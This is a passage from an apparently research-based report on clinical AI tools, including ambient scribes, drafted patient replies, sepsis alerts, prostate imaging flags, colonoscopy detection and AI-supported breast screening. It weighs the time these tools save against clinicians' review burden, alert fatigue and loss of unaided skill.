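At UCLA, work exhaustion on a scale from 0 to 4 fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, relative to the control group. Only the DAX reduction was statistically significant. In the Wisconsin trial, a five-point score that combines exhaustion with detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion dropped from 56.1% to 35.4%. The effect didn't fade during the trial. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold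 for significance.

#### Errors and quality

Neither trial planted errors, so the results can't show what share of mistakes the clinicians missed. UCLA physicians reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild adverse event. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, said the technology "requires active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

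The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for drawing information together. A model can compare a note with a record of the conversation, but it can't check whether the doctor listened to the patient's chest. Professional coders rated a separate sample of 6,110 notes on how well the text supported the billing diagnosis. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for the others. Better support for the diagnosis helps the hospital get paid, but a note can support its bill and still omit something the next doctor needs.

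UW Health has since cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, and its scribe costs have fallen by $4.4 million. The clinicians who stopped using scribes were already reading and signing someone else's draft, so the change probably added little to their review time. Reviewing drafts is a new task for clinicians who used to type their own notes.

### Five health systems

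Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues analysed the logs of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (JAMA, April 2026). Of these clinicians, 1,809 gained access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Anyone with access counted as an adopter, even if they never opened the software. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change among adopters with the change among other clinicians over the same months to remove trends common to both groups.

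The table shows changes in time, in minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients, compared with clinicians without access. "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Group | Documentation | All record time | Record time outside hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | −16.0 | −13.4 | −3.1 (n.s.) | +0.49 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | −27.3 | −21.3 | −5.5 (n.s.) | +1.02 |
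| All other adopters | −9.8 | −9.1 | −1.9 (n.s.) | +0.20 (n.s.) |
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | −3.4 (n.s.) | +0.18 (n.s.) |
| Surgical specialties | −7.0 | −2.8 (n.s.) | −5.1 (n.s.) | +0.37 (n.s.) |

The 16 minutes saved are about 10% of documentation time, close to the 9.5% that Nabla saved in the randomised trial. The 13.4 minutes saved are only about 3% of clinicians' total time in the record. According to NEJM Clinician, primary care clinicians in the study spent about an hour in the record for every hour of clinical care before they had a scribe, and adopters across all specialties saved about two minutes of each hour in the record.

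#### Where the saved time went

Documentation time fell by 2.6 minutes more than total record time, so clinicians spent part of the saving on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest this work may have included answering messages, dealing with test results and reviewing documentation for accuracy, which is a form of verification burden. They did not measure how clinicians reallocated their time, so the share of the 2.6 minutes spent on verification is unknown.

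Clinicians spent some of the remaining saved time seeing patients. A clinician with three full days of clinic a week would save about 40 minutes of record time, and half an extra 30-minute visit would use 15 of those minutes. Calling the visits "extra" is slightly misleading, because in the unadjusted averages weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.47 among adopters and 1.83 among the others. The researchers estimate that adoption brought in $167 more per clinician per month. In a commentary summarised in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, researchers at Kaiser Permanente warned that health systems risk wasting the benefit of the saved time if they rely on extra visits to pay for scribes.

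Little of the time saved came from work outside scheduled hours, which fell by an estimated 3.1 minutes in the main analysis. That fall could be chance, though some of the researchers' alternative analyses found a statistically significant one. Lisa Rotenstein, the lead author, said in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* that the benefit may not be about going home earlier. Her co-author Rebecca Mishuris says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that savings this modest are unlikely to fully explain the falls in burnout that other studies report.

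At Providence, a health system based in Washington state, after-hours documentation did not fall when clinicians started using an AI scribe, but it declined steadily later on, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*. The researchers suspect that clinicians were at first checking their notes for accuracy after hours, and did less of this as they got used to the tool. The logs would look the same whether clinicians had learned where the tool's mistakes tend to be or had stopped looking for them.

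#### Low use and self-selection

Only 577 of the 1,809 adopters (32%) were known to have used the scribe in at least half of their visits. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers had no usage data for 452 adopters. Among the adopters with usage data, the share was 43%.

Regular users of the scribe saved nearly three times as much documentation time as the rest, but a hospital might not get the same savings by pushing everyone to use it more. Clinicians have good reason to keep using a scribe if it saves them time and to stop if they find themselves rewriting every draft. A reluctant surgeon required to use it in every visit might save much less than 27 minutes.

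The same problem affects the comparison between adopters and non-adopters. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who did were already spending more time in the record than their colleagues (7.4 hours per eight scheduled hours, against 7.0), so they had more time to save. The two groups' trends were mostly similar before adoption, which is reassuring, but the method can't detect other changes that happened at the same time as adoption, such as a clinician deciding to get her paperwork under control.

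About three-quarters of the non-adopters came from one system, Mass General Brigham, but Rotenstein and colleagues found that leaving it out did not weaken the results. Their estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption, and they warn that results may differ in busier clinics outside academic medicine. They also found that resident physicians saved 94 minutes of documentation, but only 37 residents had a scribe.

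### Emergency departments

Preiksaitis and colleagues studied 10,344 emergency visits handled by 100 senior physicians at Stanford between February 2025 and March 2026. The physicians chose at each visit whether to use an AI scribe, and used it in 18.2% of visits. After adjustment for differences between patients and between physicians, documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds (about 28%) less per visit with the scribe. Documentation after the shift took 9.1 seconds longer, which offset about an eighth of the saving.

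The researchers calculate that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in a shift would save about 24 minutes. At the rate of use they observed, the saving would be about four minutes.

Physicians tended to use the scribe for easier cases. These patients were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of them had a video consultation, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences, then checked for any they had missed. If the scribe visits were simply easier, physicians should also have spent less time on tasks unrelated to notes, such as entering orders. They mostly didn't, which is good evidence that the scribe had a real effect.

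A second check was weaker. The researchers randomly shuffled which of each physician's visits counted as scribe visits, and the time saving disappeared. That rules out a quirk of the statistical model, but the saving would also have disappeared if it came entirely from physicians using the scribe for easier cases, because shuffling breaks that link too.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, from an Australian public hospital, reports larger time savings of 35.3% to 40.8%. The researchers calculated these from transcripts, drafts and final notes, using assumed reading and typing speeds. Their method counts reading time, which Epic's logs partly miss, but it assumes that physicians read at a steady pace and never pause to question a detail, such as whether the patient said left or right.

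### What clinicians change in the drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial AI scribes. The researchers found 1,804 changes, grouped them into 713 edited passages, and classified each passage under one or more subjects.

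| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Medical versus everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians mostly corrected or added facts and only occasionally polished the prose. One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. Another clinician narrowed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which starts in one part of the brain and resists treatment. A third deleted a statement that a brain-wave test had not been done. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" takes a second to type, but the doctor has to think about the diagnosis first.

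Clinicians sometimes edit drafts for reasons other than error. A specialist may add a detail that she never said aloud, which the scribe could not have known, or shorten a paragraph because she prefers short ones. Eight coders sorted the passages and agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Because the study included only notes that clinicians had edited, it can't show how often they sign a draft unchanged.

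*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which clinicians rated 494 of their notes. They reported that 21.1% had needed no editing, 62.5% had needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, and 7.9% had needed changes to more than half of it. The evaluation described earlier found errors in 31 of 44 scribe drafts, which leaves about 30% without errors, so it isn't alarming by itself that a fifth of the notes went unedited. It matters more whether the unedited notes were the ones without errors, and the clinicians who rated the notes had also signed them.

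Among the 45 clinicians in Hawaii who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, logged time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day. There was no control group, and the UCLA result suggests that some of this drop might have happened without the scribe. Logged work in the evenings and at weekends fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. Yet the number of clinicians who reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to 6 out of 79. The survey covered everyone, while the logs covered only the heavy users, who should have saved more time, so the difference in samples makes the gap harder to explain. Harvey and colleagues think that clinicians may have misjudged their hours, or that the scribe spared them mental effort that had felt like extra hours.

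The final notes in Hawaii were 7% longer than before, at about 6,100 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading that takes about four minutes. The logs recorded 5.6 minutes per appointment, enough for one full reading and some editing, though clinicians presumably skim the parts they know well. O'Kane and colleagues also found longer notes elsewhere, with a smaller share of the text typed by the clinician. Longer notes take each later reader slightly more time. At Stanford, however, notes written with the scribe were 690 characters shorter.

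Even useful drafts can require editing. A physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* called the tool very valuable and intended to keep using it, but said "it simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing".

### Drafted replies to patients

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, by Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), cites figures showing that clinicians receive up to 20 messages a day through online patient portals and spend up to 50 minutes a day on them, more than a third of it outside working hours. Several hospitals have connected a language model to the inbox to draft answers from the message and parts of the patient's record. The clinician can edit or ignore the draft.

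Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied 919 replies to patient messages by 100 physicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, where GPT-4 wrote drafts in Dutch. Physicians saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The hospital did not let anyone send a draft without opening it first. Physicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those cases they replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft.

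| Median | Blank page | Draft, at least 10% kept | Draft, less than 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds from viewing the message to starting a reply | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Seconds from starting to sending | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 153 | 171 |
| Words in the reply sent | 34 | 54 | 37 |

(The first two rows don't add up to the third because medians don't add.)

When physicians mostly kept a draft, it saved them 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds before they began. A draft shortens the typing, but physicians still have to read the message and decide what to say. They also have to read the draft, compare it with that decision and with the record, and work out which parts to keep. When the draft is no good, they do this extra work and the typing as well, which probably explains the 171 seconds.

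In the hospital's own example comparing a GPT-4 draft with a doctor's reply, a patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft said that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and that it would be best to wait until then. The doctor began with some sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, identified the test as one for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, and explained what would happen if the value was high. The draft was accurate enough, but it left out information the doctor thought was important.

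Physicians chose when to use a draft, presumably when it looked promising, so the comparison probably makes the drafts look more useful than they are. The researchers also left out replies with very long pauses, assuming these were interruptions, but some may have been physicians looking something up. Replies built on drafts were about 60% longer, which may please patients or just give them more to read.

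US studies with other designs found much the same. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies, several of them in real inboxes. In one, Tai-Seale and colleagues gave GPT-4 drafts to 52 primary care physicians, who started at two different times, and compared them with 70 others. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time and reply length but did not change reply time. Physicians tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and rewrite its substance.

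Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 clinicians, including nurses and pharmacists, who used them for 20% of messages on average. Reading, writing and overall response times did not change, but task load and work exhaustion scores fell significantly, which is surprising given how rarely the drafts were used. A draft may help with getting started, the hardest part of an awkward message, without saving much time. But there was no control group, and only 73 people answered the survey, so enthusiasm for the pilot could also explain some of the fall. In a different deployment, by Yan and colleagues, 72% of surveyed clinicians thought the drafts could reduce cognitive load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

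Drafted messages often go unused too. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts. In another hospital, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Reading a draft before rejecting it takes time, but perhaps not much, since Groningen physicians who chose to start from a blank page did so after a median of 34 seconds with the message.

GPT-4 drafted the replies in all of these inboxes. It is now several generations old, and newer models should write drafts that need less rewriting. Going by the Groningen times, a physician given a draft that needed no changes would still spend about 53 seconds reading and deciding, but could save most of the 88 seconds of writing. That would save about 70 seconds a message, or 23 minutes a day for someone who answers 20 messages, which is as much as the Wisconsin clinicians saved on their notes.

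That calculation holds only if 53 seconds is long enough to find a mistake. In the planted-error experiment with simulated messages, physicians missed two-thirds of the problems. In a study by Chen and colleagues, also in Hu and colleagues' review, cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages and judged that about 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If a newer model reduced that to one draft in a thousand, a physician who answered 20 messages a day would see a dangerous one about every ten weeks.

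## Observations of clinical tools that flag findings and raise alerts

Scribe software does the typing and leaves the doctor to edit the draft, whereas alerts and image flags usually take over none of her work. She still examines the patient or reads the scan, and she also has to decide whether each alert or flag is right. In the formula for net time saved, the review time R is therefore added to T. A flag can make up for that time only by shortening her search or by marking something she would have missed.

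A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to stop what she is doing and look at the child, whereas a doctor can review a draft when ready. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes the paperwork that follows an alert or risk score. Clinicians often have to acknowledge alerts that told them nothing new and record why they disagree with a score. Staff on wards and in intensive care can face dozens of alerts a shift, sometimes from several vendors' tools about the same patient. The article is an opinion piece and gives no timings.

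### Why most alerts about a rare illness are false

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports a sepsis rate of 0.34% across 331,061 visits to two American emergency departments. At that rate, a department that saw 100,000 children a year would see 340 with sepsis. A hypothetical alert that flagged 90% of the children with sepsis and 10% of the others would correctly flag 306 children and wrongly flag 9,966, so 97% of its alerts would be false.

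If a nurse or doctor needs five minutes to check each alert, the checks take 856 hours a year, or about five months of one person's full-time work. The hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer alerts. The table compares the two thresholds, using made-up accuracy figures.

| Setting | Correct alerts | False alerts | Sepsis cases not flagged | Hours of checking | Hours per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
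| Sensitive (flags 90% of cases, 10% of other children) | 306 | 9,966 | 34 | 856 | 2.8 |
| Strict (flags 60% of cases, 2% of other children) | 204 | 1,993 | 136 | 183 | 0.9 |

The sensitive setting takes 673 more hours and finds 102 more children, or about 6.6 hours for each extra child. Sepsis kills, so most hospitals would gladly spend that time. But staff may have recognised many of these children without the alert. If they would have spotted two-thirds of the 306, the alert takes 8.4 hours for each child it adds, instead of 2.8.

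The calculation also assumes that staff check later alerts as carefully as early ones, which alert fatigue makes unlikely. If they came to spend 30 seconds on each alert and dismissed half of the correct ones, checking time would fall from 856 hours to 86, but 153 children with sepsis would get no benefit from being flagged.

The same arithmetic applies to real models. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used records from five American health systems to predict which children would develop sepsis within 48 hours. The better of its two methods scored 0.94 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that, given one child who went on to develop sepsis and one who didn't, the model gives the first child the higher risk score 94% of the time. That is a high score, but the measure doesn't account for how rare sepsis is.

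The likelihood ratio, which compares how often the model flags children who develop sepsis with how often it flags the rest, is more useful here. For this method it ranged from 4.67 to 6.18, so a flag raises a child's chance of sepsis from 0.34% to between 1 in 64 and 1 in 48. The researchers' own count was similar, with the models expected to trigger 45 to 68 evaluations for each child who developed sepsis, according to Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026). For half the alerts to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be almost 300.

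These were difficult cases, since the study left out children who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first four hours. An early warning about a child whom the doctor was about to send home is worth a lot of checking. Elizabeth Alpern, one of the researchers, called the result "a good start" but said that departments would need to consider workload and alarm fatigue. She wants a flag to make the team reconsider whether to discharge or monitor the child, without launching the full sepsis response, and limiting the response this way would keep R small.

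### Sepsis alerts and medication warnings in use

Kandaswamy and colleagues asked 40 doctors and nurses in a children's emergency department in Atlanta to rate their workload on the NASA-TLX before and after the hospital introduced a sepsis model. Gong and colleagues report that the average rose from 43 to 57, which is a large increase because they cite 10 points as the smallest difference that matters in practice. Staff still rated their trust in the tool at 3.8 out of 5.

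Gong and colleagues link the increase in workload to verification burden and alert fatigue, though the NASA-TLX measures neither. Some of the extra effort may have been useful, for example if a nurse considered sepsis in a child she would otherwise have passed over. The study had no comparison group, so a busier season could account for some of the rise.

At the two emergency departments with the 0.34% rate, the alert interrupted the nurse, and the clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the child. If three people spent five minutes on a huddle for every alert in the example above, the total would rise from 856 hours to 2,568. After the hospitals introduced the alert, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came 10 minutes sooner, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

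The death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but that could easily be chance. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alert led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no child did better. The model also predicted sepsis less accurately than its vendor had reported, so a hospital that planned its staffing from the vendor's figures might have underestimated how much checking the alerts would need.

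Sepsis is more common on adult wards, so staff spend less time on alerts for each case found. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model that Epic supplied with its record system on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of stays, and roughly one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. At five minutes per flagged patient, staff would have spent about 40 minutes for each case found, compared with nearly three hours in the children's example. But the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so staff would have had to watch the unflagged patients as closely as they would without it.

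Some hospitals have one person review the alerts, including the false alarms. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study based on interviews with staff who used a programme called Sepsis Watch, describes a new job the programme created, the Sepsis Watch nurse. The nurse protects doctors from most of the interruptions and gets better at judging the alerts by seeing all of them. A study that measured only the doctors' workload would leave out the hours the nurse spends on this work.

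How quickly clinicians respond also seems to matter. Smith, in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, describes TREWS, a sepsis alert system whose patients got antibiotic orders sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That comparison probably overstates the alert's benefit, because clinicians are quickest to confirm alerts for patients who already look ill.

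Medication warnings have a much longer record. They appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that might interact with another or trigger an allergy, and most follow fixed rules rather than AI. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding is often correct, because the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. A high override rate therefore shows that the warnings waste time. To learn whether they also fail to protect patients, reviewers have to check the overridden warnings and count those the doctor should have heeded.

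### Flags on prostate scans and biopsies

Wenderott and colleagues observed radiologists at a German university hospital before and after it introduced Quantib Prostate, software that helps them read and report prostate MRI scans. According to Radiology Business, they recorded 50 readings before and 41 after. The average time for the whole workflow rose from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. For scans that looked highly suspicious, the time to make the diagnosis rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, a statistically significant increase. The radiologists reported no change in workload or stress.

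The extra seven minutes are plausible. A suspicious scan gives the radiologist several areas to compare with the software's marks, and a disagreement about cancer is hard to dismiss quickly. However, only some of the 91 scans were highly suspicious, and the radiologists had used the software for three months at most, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the increase. Gong and colleagues interpret the study as a sign that diagnostic AI may increase cognitive demands. The questionnaires don't support that interpretation, since only the time increased.

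An experiment with similar software found the opposite. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read 30 stored prostate scans twice, four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. With the software, their median time per scan was 185 seconds instead of 423, and they found 59% of the significant cancers instead of 40%.

Without the software, the radiologists in the experiment took about seven minutes per scan, less than half as long as the German radiologists spent on suspicious scans. They were reading old scans, so no patient's treatment depended on whether they accepted the software's marks. A radiologist whose report will send a man for a biopsy has more reason to examine every mark. Reading times in an experiment are therefore a poor guide to those in a clinic, although a well-designed tool could still help there. *Automated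 MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports that a newer tool, used on 1,978 consecutive patients, was associated with a 32% reduction in radiology workload. That tool estimates one risk for the whole patient and helps with writing the report, so it may have replaced some of the radiologists' work, whereas the German software mostly added marks to check.

The order in which experts and AI review a case also matters. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* followed pathologists at three English hospitals who used AI to examine tissue samples. In 386 cases, they reached their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. They then changed the diagnosis or the cancer grade in 21 cases (5.4%), and in five of these the change might have affected treatment. They therefore took a second look at about 77 cases for each change that might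 have affected treatment.

At one of the hospitals, pathologists saw the AI's opinion while they examined the sample, and reports came back 30.1 hours sooner on average than without AI. That turnaround includes time the sample spends waiting, so the pathologists did not save 30 hours of work. Pathologists using AI also ordered fewer extra laboratory tests at all three hospitals, which may explain part of the faster turnaround. Seeing the AI's opinion from the start can save time, but it makes automation bias more likely. Pathologists who consult the AI only after their own reading keep their independent judgement, but the AI can't shorten that reading. AI triage in breast screening avoids this trade-off for some scans by removing one of the human readings.

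#### Burnout among radiologists

The German radiologists' stress scores came from one department over a few months. Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 hospitals in China and found burnout in 40.9% of those who regularly used AI and 38.6% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that regular AI users had 20% higher odds of burnout.

The gap is small, and participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether AI use or burnout came first. Hospitals with too many scans and too few radiologists have the most reason to buy AI, and their staff would be more burned out with or without it. The survey is better evidence that image-reading AI has not yet relieved radiologists on a large scale. A big benefit would probably have shown up, unless the busiest departments were the ones using AI.

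### Decision support that lowered the load

Two clinical decision tools seem to have made the work easier. One, which Sanderson and colleagues tested in Australia, guides massive transfusion, the rapid replacement of a bleeding patient's blood. According to Gong and colleagues' summary, 44 doctors and nurses worked through simulated emergencies with the software and with a paper protocol. Their workload on the NASA-TLX scale averaged 57.1 with the software and 64.5 on paper, and they also made decisions faster with the software. The workload difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 10 points that Gong and colleagues treat as meaningful.

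The other tool, PedsGuide, is a mobile app that takes paediatricians through clinical guidelines. In a simulation with 32 doctors, ratings of mental demand were 6.34 with the app and 11.8 without it, according to the review's results table. But the review's discussion section reports that the app improved adherence to guidelines without lowering mental workload, so the transfusion study is the safer example. Gong and colleagues also describe RADHawk, which gives radiology trainees relevant knowledge while they write reports and which reduced their cognitive load, but they give no scores.

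All three tools help with a task that the clinician has already begun. A team giving a massive transfusion has to work out what to give next, and the software replaces a paper chart that someone would otherwise have to read under pressure, which reduces T in the formula. The team already knows the patient is bleeding, so false alarms are hardly a problem. The sepsis alert, by contrast, prompts staff to consider an illness that most of the flagged children don't have.

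The settings may also explain some of the contrast. The transfusion and PedsGuide studies each lasted one simulated session, while the Atlanta staff worked with their alert for months. A fair comparison would test an alert and an on-request tool for the same illness in the same department. A sepsis checklist that nurses open when they are worried would probably score much better on workload than an alert, but it would not help a child nobody was worried about.

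### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that may turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that checking these boxes adds 9 to 34 seconds per examination. Doctors using the software also remove 11% to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless, which a laboratory must then examine.

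AI software can substantially improve doctors' detection of adenomas, the main type of precancerous polyp, during colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. However, a three-month trial at Stanford, Zhou's own hospital, found no improvement, and the unit stopped using the software.

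Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how having the AI software affects doctors' unaided work. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that they found adenomas in 226 of the earlier patients (28.4%) and 145 of the later ones (22.4%). The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, that continuous exposure to AI might have "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

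Zhou's main objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. The earlier group had more women (62% against 55%), but this can't explain the drop, because men have more adenomas. Unrecorded differences still could. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If the doctors hurried on days without the software, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill, and a rule about inspection time might fix the problem. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change, so the drop may not have affected the patients with the most serious growths.

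*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting harm from detection software. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

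| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved with the software, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Six doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two stayed the same. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, is below that interval, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. However, the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. Its evidence about the less experienced doctors is also weaker, because three of the seven performed 25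 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill might dip during use and recover afterwards. This would reassure a hospital worried about a software failure, but it is less reassuring about supervision, because supervisors check the tool while it is in use. They have to notice the polyps that the software has not boxed, and an earlier experiment, which both Zhou and Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on.

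Suppose, with made-up figures, that the software marks 80 of every 100 adenomas and a doctor would find 60 of 100 on her own. If the two miss adenomas independently of each other, she finds 12 of the 20 unmarked ones and 8 go unseen. If her own detection falls by a fifth, to 48 in 100, more than 10 go unseen, an increase of 30%. The average number of adenomas found per patient in Poland fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the decline is real, m rises the longer the tool stays in use. The rise is hard to notice because the software keeps drawing boxes and the total number of polyps found may still be higher than before.

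Learning with detection software may affect doctors differently from switching to it late in a career. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with the software later did better examinations on their own than conventionally trained colleagues. The boxes the software draws around suspected polyps may teach beginners what flat or half-hidden ones look like. The study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

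## Programmes in which experts check only part of the output

A supervisor spends reading time (R in the formula for net time saved) on every output she reviews, so the surest way to save more time is to review fewer outputs. In the earlier example of the specialist's letters, one draft in fifty contains an error, and each missed error takes 120 minutes to repair. Checking every draft carefully saves 13.6 minutes a letter. Checking a random one in ten and sending the rest unread saves 24.4 minutes a letter, but 18 letters in a thousand go out with an error, compared with one in a thousand when she checks them all. If each missed error took 1,000 minutes to repair, checking every letter would save more time.

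An organisation that checks only part of its automated output needs a way to estimate what it missed. Breast screening programmes can count the women who develop cancer before their next appointment, and litigators read a sample of the documents they set aside.

### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

Many screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that each radiologist therefore reads hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

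In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, AI software scored each mammogram in one group for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

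PRAIM, the German study, covered 463,094 women and was not randomised. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, but they could choose to use software that marked some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, two readers | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about 53,000 | about 53,000 | 260,739 | 202,355 |
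| Human readings per woman | about 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that turned out to be cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Cancers between screenings per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | – | – |

(The MASAI recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.)

#### Reading workload

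*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% fall in reading workload in MASAI. This figure evidently counts readings rather than minutes, since about 90% of the scans went to one reader instead of two, which would cut the number of readings by 45%. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, a 44.2% fall means about 88,000 fewer readings, or nearly 1,500 hours at a minute each. The time saved could be smaller, because a radiologist who knows that no colleague will look at the scan, and who has the software's opinion to consider, may read more slowly. If each remaining reading took 50% longer, the time saved would fall from 44% to 16%.

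PRAIM removed no readings, so it could save time only if radiologists spent less of it on scans the software had marked as normal. Denmark's national programme lies between the two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reader workload there fell by 33.5% with AI, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about a fifth. That comparison wasn't randomised either.

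#### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists in the AI group of MASAI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and that the interim false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers does not show that the programme missed fewer, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women.

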